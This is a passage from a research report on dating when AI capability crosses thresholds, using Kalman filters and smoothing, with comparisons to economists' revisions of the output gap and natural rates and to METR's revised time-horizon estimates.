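where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here the threshold is 1.14 standard deviations above the estimate, which gives 13%. Before the test it was 12%. The good score raised the estimate but also made it more precise, and these two effects nearly cancel out.

The example's scale and noise are realistic. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or 3.5 points a quarter. Its 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points.

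### Filtered and smoothed estimates

The 155.2 is a *filtered estimate*, which uses only data available by the date it describes. A *smoothed estimate* also uses later data. Suppose the next quarter's system gets a reading of 163. The prediction was 159.2, so the surprise is 3.8 points, and the filtered estimate for the second quarter becomes 161.3. Part of that surprise also bears on the first quarter, because a system that scores this high is more likely to have come after one that was already better than it looked. The smoothing formula passes some of the correction back:

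$$\hat\theta_{1|2} = \hat\theta_{1|1} + J\,\big(\hat\theta_{2|2} - \hat\theta_{2|1}\big), \qquad J = \frac{P_{1|1}}{P_{2|1}} = \frac{2.44}{4.69} = 0.52$$

Although nobody tested the first system again, the estimate for the first quarter rises from 155.2 to 156.3, with a standard deviation of 1.32, and the probability of having crossed the threshold rises from 13% to 29%. Economists revise their estimates of hidden levels in the same way when later data come in.

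A retest of the old system can have a much larger effect. Suppose there is no second-quarter reading, but the evaluators retest the first system with better elicitation and get 160 instead of 156. If 160 replaces the old reading, the filtered estimate becomes 157.7 and the probability of having crossed the threshold becomes 66%. An analyst who kept both readings and treated them as equally noisy would get 157.0 and 51%. That would be a mistake if a poor scaffold caused the low 156, since that error isn't random.

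### Choosing the drift and the variances

The drift and the variances are given in the example, but a real analyst has to estimate them, usually by choosing the values that make the observed surprises most probable. Reasoning models have been at the frontier for only about two years, so there are about eight quarterly readings, too few to estimate the shock variance very precisely.

The choice of shock variance affects the result. If the analyst had allowed a shock variance of 9 in the second quarter, the reading of 163 would mostly have counted as a jump between the two systems. The smoothed estimate for the first quarter would have been 155.8, and the probability of a crossing would have been 20% rather than 29%. AI developers sometimes make large jumps from one release to the next, so smoothing across releases requires care.

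The observation variance $r$ is easy to set too low. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks, which each AI attempts several times. If the attempts were independent, an AI's attempts at a task should have been all successes or all failures in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. Repeated attempts therefore provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. An analyst who treated them as independent would underestimate $r$, and each new reading would move the estimate too far.

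A constant drift is also doubtful, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Suppose a filter assumes a drift of 1.5 points a quarter when the true rate is 3.5, with the variances from the example. Each quarter adds 2 points of growth that the filter didn't predict, and each reading corrects about half of the error. In the long run, the filtered estimate is about 1.8 points too low, which is about half a quarter of progress at the true rate. The usual remedy is to treat the drift as a hidden quantity that also changes from quarter to quarter. The estimate then catches up after an acceleration, but it is noisier because the filter has to estimate more from the same few readings.

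The drift also depends on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If capability grew steadily, its growth measured in log minutes would seem to accelerate suddenly as systems passed through that range.

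### Why better elicitation looks like growing capability

So far the bias of the test has been constant. In practice, evaluators improve their scaffolds and prompts while developers improve their systems, and both raise scores. To represent this, the analyst can add the elicitation gap $g_t$ as a second hidden quantity:

$$y_t = \theta_t - g_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad g_t = g_{t-1} - c + \zeta_t$$

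The gap shrinks by $c$ points a quarter on average, with a random part $\zeta_t$, so readings rise by an average of $d + c$ a quarter. We can estimate this sum from the readings, but not $d$ and $c$ separately. The table shows two invented histories that produce identical readings when noise is left out.

| Quarter | Reading | History A: capability | History A: gap | History B: capability | History B: gap |
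|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 156 | 6 |
| 1 | 154 | 154 | 0 | 159 | 5 |
| 2 | 158 | 158 | 0 | 162 | 4 |

With a threshold of 157, the hidden level crosses between quarters 1 and 2 in history A and a quarter earlier in history B. Future readings will also differ, because in history B they will rise more slowly once the gap has closed.

A Kalman filter with two hidden quantities still produces an answer, so the problem may be easy to overlook. Suppose the evaluators had introduced a new scaffold in the second quarter of the earlier example, just before the reading of 163. If the analyst assumes the scaffold's effect has mean zero and variance 4, the filter estimates the system's capability at 160.6 instead of 161.3. With a variance of 16, the estimate is 159.9. The quarterly readings give no reason to prefer either variance, so the split between capability and scaffold effect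 comes from the analyst's assumptions.

Researchers run into the same difficulty outside capability testing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company's "2x" mandate, tried to separate the effect of better AI models from that of developers' growing experience with them. As a check, the researchers pretended that a model had been released in August 2025, when none had, to see whether their method would wrongly find an effect. They concluded that they could not attribute even a large positive coefficient for one real release to the release itself, because usage speeding up on the same date would have produced the same data.

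Retesting old systems with the new method breaks the tie. The old system's capability is the same in both tests, so it drops out of the difference:

$$y_{\text{new method}} - y_{\text{old method}} = g_{\text{old method}} - g_{\text{new method}} + \text{noise}$$

In quarter 1, a retest of the quarter 0 system should give 150 in history A and 151 in history B. One retest would rarely distinguish the histories, because the difference between two readings with variance 4 has a standard deviation of 2.8. Averaging over eight old systems lowers this to 1, which is still as large as the 1-point change. Waiting would reduce the number of retests needed. After six quarters, the gap in history B would have closed completely, and a single old system would score 6 points higher with the newest method than it did originally.

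This works only if the new method helps old and new systems about equally. A scaffold that lets a system work for hours probably adds little to a weak system that loses track after ten minutes, so retesting the weak system would underestimate how much the scaffold helps a strong one. Retests also measure only changes in the gap. If untried techniques could raise every system's score by 3 points, the old and new readings would both be 3 points too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

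Test designers use a similar method when the questions change rather than the elicitation. The procedure in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) generates new questions for systems that are too strong or too weak for the existing ones, then runs a reference panel of models on the new questions to place them on the existing scale. Human judges' standards can also drift, as the title of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) suggests, so they would need a comparable check. That paper's analysis holds each model's strength fixed and estimates one rating per model from about 1.8 million comparisons.

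Forecasters can avoid the question by making separate forecasts for different levels of elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives one set of predictions for AI agents with little elicitation and another for state-of-the-art agents.

### Bounded scores and one-sided errors

The Kalman filter requires readings that are a linear function of capability, with the same amount of noise at every capability level. Raw scores on most benchmarks meet neither condition. They flatten out near 0% and 100%, so the variance of their noise depends on the level the analyst is trying to estimate.

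Saturation is the extreme case. Suppose that every system above 156 gets full marks on the only test in the first quarter of the example, and that the new system gets full marks too. If we ignore noise, the analyst learns only that the system's level is at least 156. Cutting off the predicted distribution below 156 gives an estimate of 157.4 and a 54% probability that the system has crossed the threshold. If the analyst instead entered the result as an ordinary reading of 156, the filter would give a probability of 13%.

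*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) models the scores themselves with a beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. If the expected score is $\mu$, the variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(1+\phi)$, where $\phi$ measures how consistent the benchmark is. The paper's curve starts at the score a system would get by guessing, such as 25% with four answer options.

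With curves like this, the filter no longer has an exact formula. *Estimation and Inference for Latent Markov Models by Fourier Recursions* (2026) lists the usual alternatives. The extended Kalman filter replaces the curve with its tangent at the predicted level, which works poorly where the curve bends sharply. The unscented Kalman filter passes a few carefully chosen points through the curve. Particle filters and Markov chain Monte Carlo methods use simulation.

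A particle filter represents the hidden level by thousands of guesses, called particles. Each quarter, the computer moves every particle by the drift plus a random shock and weights it by how probable the observed score would be if that particle were the true level. The probability that the level has crossed $\tau$ is the share of the weight on particles above $\tau$. The computer then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. *Language-Aided State Estimation* (2025) traces the method to work by Gordon and colleagues in 1993. Its drawbacks are that the results vary from run to run and that nearly all the weight can fall on a few particles after a surprising observation.

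*Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) tested the accuracy of a particle filter in a case that a Kalman filter can solve exactly. Over 200 time steps, the hidden level drifted out of an acceptable range and later returned. With 500, 2,000 and 5,000 particles, the particle filter closely matched both the exact estimate of the level and the exact probability that the level was within the range. No run missed the crossing or the recovery.

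Weak elicitation is also one-sided, since it can lower a score but not raise it. For the earlier reading of 156, suppose that weak elicitation lowers scores by a random amount averaging 2 points, with small shortfalls more common than large ones (an exponential distribution). The estimate then rises from 155.2 to 155.9, and the probability of having crossed rises from 13% to 25%. An ordinary Kalman filter gives almost the same probability for this reading if the analyst adds 2 points to the score and increases the observation variance to account for the variation in shortfalls. But with a first-quarter reading of 163, the one-sided model gives an estimate of 159.9 and the adjusted Kalman filter gives 158.8, because weak elicitation can't explain a surprisingly high score.

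*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) extends the one-sided view with a model in which a system below the danger threshold never triggers a detection, but one above it may go undetected. *Asymmetric uncertainty* (2020), an economics paper on estimating the current state of the economy from incomplete data, allows for lopsided errors by letting their spread and skew change over time. The model's likelihood generally has an exact formula, which avoids the need for simulation.

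### What researchers have built

There appears to be no published state-space model of the capability of AI systems. The ingredients exist, and other fields have combined them for decades. A *dynamic item response model* uses an item response curve as the observation equation and lets the test-taker's ability change over time. Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025), in *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*, review this work. The best-known example is the Martin–Quinn scores, which track the ideology of US Supreme Court justices from their votes. Each justice's position $x$ follows

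$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad x_t \sim \mathcal{N}(x_{t-1}, \sigma_t^2)$$

which is the first equation of this section without the drift. Other researchers have adapted the approach to governments' respect for human rights and to adaptive tests in education.

A known weakness of these models is that each shock adds to the prior variance of the level, so the prior becomes very loose late in a series. Martin–Quinn scores can therefore become extreme for justices at the end of their careers. In the invented example, 12 quarters without a test would raise the variance from 4 to 31. For AI, this would be worst for the newest systems, which matter most and are always at the end of the series. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every trajectory stays around a fixed average with a constant spread. This seems reasonable for political views, but a model of AI capability would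 also need a rising trend.

They also stress that estimates from different dates have to be on the same scale. Epoch AI presumably ensures this by fixing the values of two systems, since its September table lists GPT-5 at exactly 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, with no intervals.

Some game rating systems work like a simple filter. Elo, the chess rating system, stores one number per player, while Glicko and TrueSkill add an uncertainty that grows while a player is inactive, as *CoArena* (2026) notes. This growth is the same as the predict step with zero drift. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies TrueSkill to language models, including the parameter that widens the uncertainty between rounds. However, its rounds are batches of test questions rather than calendar dates, so the method ranks models without tracking how capability changes over time.

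Some studies of AI include parts of a state-space model. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits the systems' abilities and a smooth curve over release dates in one model. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), on how well AI performs labour-market tasks, includes a straight-line trend in release dates in its success curve. Neither describes a level that moves by lasting shocks. Cai and colleagues explain ability by a system's size and training data, with no equation for time. A proposal on Manifund, a funding platform, aimed for something close to a state-space model. Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova planned a Bayesian model of hidden capabilities, with forecasting as one of its uses, and received at least $18,500 for computing. Someone later asked on the project's page whether there were any results, and the page shows no reply.

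### What the usual two-step method loses

Most researchers first estimate each system's capability and then fit a trend to the estimates. Ho and colleagues fitted their scale without information about time, and then found that the frontier had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). METR estimates time horizons the same way. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are "used nowhere in the model" and matter only for the plot. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* starts from horizons and abilities that earlier models had estimated. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's published horizons by minimising squared errors.

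Fitting a trend to point estimates ignores how reliable each one is. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 9.3 points wide for the original GPT-4 and 3.6 for GPT-5 Pro, but a plain least-squares line gives both the same weight. A better trend model would need the error variance of each capability estimate, which the estimation step sometimes doesn't produce. The error bars of Ho and colleagues show how far a system's capability can move before the fit gets 5% worse. This measures sensitivity, so an analyst could not simply use it as the observation variance $r$.

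One remedy is to draw many plausible values for each system from the first step and repeat the second step with each set. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) does this to study how the price of AI services depends on capability. It warns that the draws ignore prices, which biases the estimated link between price and capability towards zero. A trend over time can be biased in the same way. If the first step pulls uncertain estimates towards a common average without regard to release date, weak old systems will look stronger and strong new ones weaker, making the trend too flat.

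Picking the best system in each period creates an error in the opposite direction. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses AI systems' performance on tasks to estimate how long the tasks take people, divides releases into two-month windows and keeps the system with the highest estimated ability in each. The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, because an estimate is more likely to be picked when its error is upward. Epoch AI similarly takes a system's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, to capture the most it can do. This is sensible if some settings really do draw out more of the system's ability. But if three settings were equally good and each score had a random error of 2 percentage points, the highest score would be 1.7 points too high on average.

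A fitted line also treats every deviation as scatter that won't affect the future. In a state-space model, part of each deviation is a lasting shock, so uncertainty grows the further ahead you forecast. With the shock variance from the example, shocks alone add a standard deviation of 3 points after a year and 4.2 after two.

For dating a crossing, the main drawback of a two-step method is that later systems can't inform the estimates of earlier ones through the trend. In the invented example, the first step alone would put the first-quarter system at 156 with a standard deviation of 2, a 31% probability of having crossed. That probability stays the same whatever the next system scores, whereas the smoothed probability is 29% if the next reading is 163 and only about 3% if it is 157. Two-step estimates do sometimes change later, because new results change the estimated difficulty of shared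 benchmarks. For example, Epoch AI listed Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 in one table and at 153.06 in a later one. But these revisions don't use what the later systems' scores imply about how far capability had already risen.

Keeping time out of the first step also lets Ho and colleagues use their estimates to look for a sudden acceleration, because they never assumed a steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian, similarly, call the exponential growth in METR's horizons "entirely empirical". A filter with a fixed drift pulls every surprising result back towards the expected path, as when it turned a reading of 163 into an estimate of 161.3. If a system really has jumped ahead, the filter will underestimate its level at first, and a developer relying only on the filtered estimate could miss a threshold crossing that the raw score showed.

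## What do economists' estimates of hidden levels show about revisions?

Economists have used state-space models for decades to estimate quantities that no statistical office measures, such as how much an economy could produce without pushing up inflation. They can check how much later data changed those estimates because earlier versions of the data have been kept. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's real-time data set shows what the official US figures looked like in each quarter from 1965 on, so researchers can compare what a method would have concluded at the time with what it concludes now. Nobody can yet run this check on a state-space model of AI capability, since none has been published, and AI evaluators have barely begun to keep such records.

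### The unemployment rate below which inflation rises

The natural rate of unemployment is probably the closest thing in economics to a capability threshold. When unemployment is below it, inflation tends to rise. Economists have an easier task than AI evaluators because governments publish the unemployment rate, so only the threshold is hidden.

Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997), in *The NAIRU, Unemployment and Monetary Policy*, start with a simple plot of US data from 1962 to 1995. It compares the change in inflation $\Delta\pi$ each year with the unemployment rate $u$ the year before. The best-fitting line is

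$$\Delta\pi_t = 2.73 - 0.44\,u_{t-1}$$

Inflation stays constant where the line crosses zero, at 2.73/0.44 = 6.2% unemployment. More elaborate versions include earlier values of both series and shocks such as energy prices, and let the natural rate change over time. Their estimates for the mid-1990s were 5.5% to 5.9%, but a typical version's 95% confidence interval was 4.3% to 7.3%. The narrowest of eight intervals for early 1994 was 4.8% to 6.6%. At the time, economists were debating whether the rate was 5.5% or 6%.

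The relationship is clear, since the estimated effect of unemployment on inflation is about four times its standard error. But individual years scatter widely around the line, so the point where it crosses zero is hard to locate. AI evaluators have the same difficulty placing $\tau$ on the scale of their tests.

A year of stable inflation doesn't show where the natural rate is either, because unobserved shocks can hide the effect of unemployment being above or below it. In 1995 and early 1996, inflation was stable while unemployment hovered around 5.6%, and some observers concluded that the natural rate must be close to 5.6%. Staiger and colleagues point out that inflation had barely changed in nine of the years between 1963 and 1995, after unemployment rates ranging from 3.8% to 7.5%. Unobserved shocks can also hide the effect of an AI model being above $\tau$, so releasing one without a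 disaster is weak evidence that the model was below it.

The width of the interval also depends on how it is calculated. In a companion chapter, *How Precise Are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?*, Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997) tested every candidate value of the natural rate and kept those that the data did not reject. With monthly data, this gave an interval of 4.7% to 8.3%. The textbook approximation gave 5.2% to 7.2%, but simulations suggested that such intervals contain the true value less often than the stated 95%. Neither interval accounts for the model being wrong. Before this work, economists had for years published estimates of the natural rate, almost always without any measure of precision.

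### The output gap in real time and in hindsight

The *output gap* is the percentage difference between what an economy produces and its potential, or trend, output. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) used eight methods to estimate the US output gap for 1966 to 1997. For each quarter, they calculated a *real-time* estimate from the data available in that quarter and a *final* estimate from the data as published in early 2000. The difference between the two estimates is the total revision.

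To find out where the revisions came from, they added two intermediate estimates. The *quasi-real* estimate uses the corrected figures from 2000, but only up to the quarter in question. The *quasi-final* estimate, which exists only for state-space models, does the same but takes the model's parameters from the full sample. The total revision then splits into three parts:

$$\text{final} - \text{real-time} = \underbrace{(\text{final} - \text{quasi-final})}_{\text{hindsight}} + \underbrace{(\text{quasi-final} - \text{quasi-real})}_{\text{parameters}} + \underbrace{(\text{quasi-real} - \text{real-time})}_{\text{corrected data}}$$

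The hindsight part is the difference between a smoothed and a filtered estimate.

The revisions were about as large as the output gap. For six of the eight methods, the typical revision (the root mean square) was larger than the standard deviation of the final gap. For five methods, the real-time and final estimates had opposite signs in more than 40% of quarters. For two of those five, the figure was 49%, so a central bank using either of those two would have been wrong nearly half the time about whether the economy was above or below potential. At the bottom of the 1975 recession, one method's real-time estimate showed an extreme slump, but its final estimate showed roughly no gap.

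The table gives the typical size of each part, in percentage points of output, for four state-space models named after their inventors. The parts don't sum to the total because they partly offset each other.

| Model | Total revision | Hindsight | Parameters | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 2.78 | 1.03 | 1.68 | 1.19 |
| Kuttner | 3.97 | 0.60 | 2.82 | 1.14 |
| Harvey–Clark | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
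| Gerlach–Smets | 2.17 | 1.02 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

Corrected data is not the largest part of the revisions for any of the four, and real-time estimates would have been unreliable even with perfect statistics, mainly because of the *end-of-sample problem*. If output falls for three quarters, the cause may be a temporary recession or a lasting slowdown in the trend, and only data from later quarters can show which. An estimate for 1975 made in 2000 can use data from after 1975, which did not exist in 1975. Decisions always depend on the latest estimate, which has no later data to support it. This also applies to a developer deciding whether to release its newest system.

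The revisions were also persistent. The correlation between one quarter's revision and the next was between 0.80 and 0.96, so an estimate that was too low usually stayed too low for a long time. The errors nearly averaged out for two methods, but for the three that assumed constant long-run growth, the average revision was between 2.5 and 4.8 points upwards. US growth had slowed, but these methods still assumed a rate closer to the old one, so they put potential output too high and the economy too far below it. With the simplest of them, a straight-line trend, every revision over 32 years was upwards. When AI progress speeds up, a capability filter with a fixed drift errs in the other direction and puts capability too low.

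Adding inflation as a second source of information about the gap made revisions larger. The Kuttner model adds it to the Watson model, and the Gerlach–Smets model adds it to the Harvey–Clark model. The extra information should help in principle, but it meant estimating eight more parameters in the Kuttner model and six more in the Gerlach–Smets model. The Kuttner model's standard errors also implied a typical revision of 1.3 points, a third of the actual figure. Only the Watson model's standard errors understated revisions similarly, implying 1.9 points when the actual figure was 2.8. Expert judgement doesn't seem to have prevented large revisions either. Federal Reserve staff estimates for the 1980s and early 1990s had a typical revision of 2.84 points, which is larger than the gap's standard deviation of 2.44.

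Small revisions would not have proved that the estimates were accurate. For a correctly specified model, the variance of the hindsight revision is the variance of the filtered estimate's error minus that of the smoothed estimate's error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{t|T} - \hat\theta_{t|t}) = P_{t|t} - P_{t|T}$$

In the invented AI example, the second reading reduces the variance of the first quarter's estimate from 2.44 to about 1.75. The typical revision is therefore about 0.8 points, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 1.3. Because revisions don't include this remaining error, Orphanides and van Norden treat their size as a lower bound on the error of real-time estimates.

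Final data can also make an indicator look better than it was. *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, a follow-up by Orphanides and van Norden, found that many final estimates of the output gap seemed quite useful for predicting inflation, but real-time estimates from the same methods did much worse. Tests of a method for predicting threshold crossings should therefore use the capability estimates available at the time of each prediction, because today's revised estimates contain information that forecasters did not have.

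### The natural rate of interest and the pile-up problem

The *natural rate of interest* is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, at which output equals its potential and inflation is stable. Laubach and Williams (2001), in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, estimate it with a Kalman filter as

$$r^*_t = c\,g_t + z_t$$

where $g_t$ is the trend growth rate of the economy and $z_t$ covers everything else, such as how patient households are. Neither is observable. When output turns out lower than the model predicted from past interest rates, the filter lowers its estimate of $r^*$ slightly.

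For US data from 1961 to 2000, the estimated rate had an average standard error of about 2 percentage points, although its standard deviation over time was only 0.8 points. The difference between filtered and smoothed estimates had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Only about a tenth of this difference disappeared each quarter, so about half would remain after a year and a half.

Laubach and Williams also had trouble estimating how much the hidden quantities move. They used maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. When a hidden level changes little compared with the noise around it, maximum likelihood estimates of the size of those changes often pile up at zero, which economists call the *pile-up problem*. Laubach and Williams got estimates of zero for the size of the shocks to both $g$ and $z$.

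A filter with a shock variance of zero gradually stops responding to new evidence. With the original shock variance of 2.25 in the invented AI example, the filter would still add about 52% of a surprise to its estimate at the eighth quarterly reading. With a variance of zero, it would add only 11% and treat the rest of a real jump as noise.

To avoid estimating too little movement in the hidden level, Laubach and Williams used a method by Stock and Watson that tests the data for a sudden break and converts the result into an estimate of how much the level moves. Their 90% interval for the movement in trend growth ran from zero to more than two and a half times the central estimate. A 2017 version of the model by Holston, Laubach and Williams implemented the method incorrectly. When *On Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (Buncic, 2020) corrected the error, the parameter that governs movement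 in $z$ fell from 0.040 to 0.013 for the US and was no longer statistically significant. Buncic's *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* explains that the error had made the estimated natural rate fall too steeply.

Clark and Kozicki's *Estimating Equilibrium Real Interest Rates in Real Time* (2004) found mixed evidence of pile-up. It affected estimates of trend growth, but in models that took potential output from official estimates, maximum likelihood produced more movement in the natural rate than the Stock–Watson method did. It is unclear how serious the problem would be for AI. AI has far fewer readings than economics, which should make pile-up more likely, but capability also seems to move much more relative to the noise.

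### Are real-time estimates still useful?

Laubach and Williams simulated a central bank that sets interest rates with a simple rule. Their measure of economic instability was 34% higher when the bank used the filtered estimate of the natural rate than when it knew the true rate, and 53% higher when it assumed a constant natural rate of 3%. But the simulation assumed that their model was true and that the bank knew potential output perfectly.

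Clark and Kozicki tested several versions of the model on 22 yearly vintages of data, from 1983 to 2004, and found the opposite. The historical average was more accurate in real time than the model's estimate. Adding data from later periods changed some estimates by several percentage points. Data corrections changed older estimates by one to two points and recent ones by about half a point. Estimates from different models for the same quarter could also differ by as much as two points, even with the latest data.

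Clark and Kozicki also tried to reduce the end-of-sample problem by extending each vintage with forecasts and then smoothing as if the forecasts were data. This helped modestly at best, and the results were sensitive to the choice of forecasting model. That seems unsurprising, since a forecast contains no new observations and can help only if the forecasting model captures something the original model leaves out, such as a tendency to return to normal levels.

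Laubach and Williams (2015), in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest Redux*, defend their method by pointing to its record after the financial crisis. The estimated natural rate fell from about 2% in 2007 to around zero by the end of 2010, and estimates made at the time were "remarkably consistent" with later ones. However, both sets are filtered, so the comparison includes revisions from corrected data and parameters but not revisions from using later data to re-estimate earlier levels. Professional forecasts and the prices of inflation-protected bonds provide better support, as they also pointed to a decline, though a much smaller one. Beyer and Wieland (2019), in *Instability, imprecision and inconsistent use of equilibrium real interest rate estimates*, re-estimated the model and remained sceptical. In the working-paper version, they argue that the estimates are too uncertain and too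 sensitive for the decline to be a reliable sign that the economy needed more stimulus.

A more modest defence, made in *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?*, is that an inaccurate estimate can still be useful if it comes with error bars that reflect its uncertainty accurately. The paper proposes judging the whole probability distribution rather than the central estimate. The Kuttner model would fail this test, but the Harvey–Clark model might pass, since its revisions were about as large as its standard errors implied.

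*Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest* suggests using survey expectations instead of the models. It notes that economists took time to agree that the natural rate had risen after the pandemic, and that such delays can be harmful. Surveys may be less helpful for AI, because people's impressions of their own productivity are a poor measure of how fast capability is rising.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

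Economic statistics come out every quarter in much the same form, whereas AI developers release systems irregularly and evaluators replace tests that have become too easy. Economic definitions change too. The US switched its main measure of output in 1992 and its method of adjusting for prices in 1996, but statisticians could recalculate past figures in the new way. The AI equivalent is to run old systems on each new test, which costs money and requires continued access to them. Evaluators who have that access can take new measurements of old systems, while economists can't go back and collect better data on the economy of 1975.

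Past economic revisions are a poor guide to which way AI estimates will move. Corrections to US output data moved the estimated gap both up and down, with an average effect of 0.1 to 0.8 points depending on the method. By contrast, weak elicitation only makes estimates of AI capability too low, so correcting it should raise them.

The output gap also stays around zero, so an error of 2 points can easily reverse its sign. AI capability trends strongly upward. Epoch AI estimated a rate of 14 index points a year, at which an error of 2 points corresponds to about seven weeks of progress. Real-time estimates could therefore be useful for a fixed threshold at a known place on the scale, even if they are as noisy as economists' estimates.

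The economic results are more worrying for thresholds that concern the pace of progress. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of that pace, so an evaluator has to compare the current trend with an earlier one. Orphanides and van Norden found that the current trend is hard to estimate because it falls at the end of the sample. The evaluator also needs later data to tell whether a doubling is sustained.

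## How far have published estimates moved when the tests or the statistics were corrected?

METR's time horizons, published for frontier systems since March 2025, are the closest thing in AI to the economists' vintages, because the old figures are still available after METR changed the tasks and corrected the statistics. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). METR raised it to 5 hours 20 minutes in January 2026 after adding tasks, then lowered it to 4 hours 53 minutes in March after fixing a mistake in the curve fit. The two revisions nearly cancelled out, but the estimates for other systems changed much more.

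### New tasks for the same systems

METR's first suite, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in January 2026, has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR has timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the times for the rest.

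The new suite raised the estimated horizons of recent systems and lowered those of older ones. The estimates rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (55%), from 94 to 121 for OpenAI's o3 (29%), from 86 to 101 for Claude Opus 4 (18%) and from 56 to 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (7%). They fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 (35%) and from 8.5 to 3.6 for a GPT-4 version from November 2023 (57%).

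METR notes that the new values generally lie within the old confidence intervals, although the new value for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 falls outside its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The intervals describe how much a horizon would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. Because 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, the estimates should have moved less than the intervals allow, so staying within them offers only limited reassurance.

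When METR changed its tasks, it also moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five systems on the old tasks in both frameworks. GPT-4o's horizon was 35% lower in Inspect and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% higher, while the other three changed by 17% or less. Much of this may be noise between runs, because only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly differently, both better in Vivaria. METR attributes most of the change between versions to the tasks and to random noise.

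METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 systems in the old version. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, some would have needed major scaffold changes, and others had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. The trend since 2019 therefore still relies on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### A stretched scale

If the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, analysts could convert old values with a single number. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested this on seven systems with horizons in both versions by fitting the line

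$$\log_2 h_{1.1} = a + b\,\log_2 h_{1.0}$$

Costa estimates a slope $b$ of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that the scale had only shifted, so the new version also stretched it. If one system's horizon was twice another's in the old version, it is about $2^{1.206} = 2.3$ times as long in the new one.

This stretch, by a factor of 1.206, accounts for nearly all of the change in METR's estimated growth rate. Under the old version, horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days. Dividing by 1.206 gives 137 days, and METR's new figure is 131. For the period since 2024, the old estimate was 109 days. Dividing it by the same factor gives 90, and METR's new figure is 89.

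The estimate rests on only seven systems, though, and its interval only just excludes 1. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size had a 63% chance of detecting a stretch as large as the one observed, and that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them would by themselves make the slope too shallow, so the true stretch could be larger. METR's rounded January values give a slope of about 1.26. Costa's data go up to August 2026, so Costa's lower slope may reflect METR's March correction.

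Whether a new test stretches the scale can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The same twelve scores gave a slope of 0.98 (almost no stretch) on the log-odds scale that item response models use, 1.31 for plain percentages and 1.98 (a large stretch) for logarithms of percentages. MMLU-Pro also changed the content of the questions, so Costa treats the comparison as a stress test rather than a conversion between the two tests.

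METR thinks the new suite probably has a slightly different mix of difficulties and so measures a slightly different quantity, which it accepts in exchange for a better suite. GPT-5's estimate therefore rose from 138 to 214 minutes partly because "time horizon" now refers to something slightly different, and only partly because an error was corrected.

### A mistake in the curve fit

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code did not choose each system's horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ by maximum likelihood alone. Instead, it maximised

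$$C \cdot \text{log-likelihood} - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

The second term penalises steep curves, so every fitted curve was a little too shallow. This matters most for systems that pass either most of the tasks or few of them. For a very strong system, the data mainly determine the upper part of the curve. If the curve is too shallow, it falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. For weak systems, the estimate tends to be too short.

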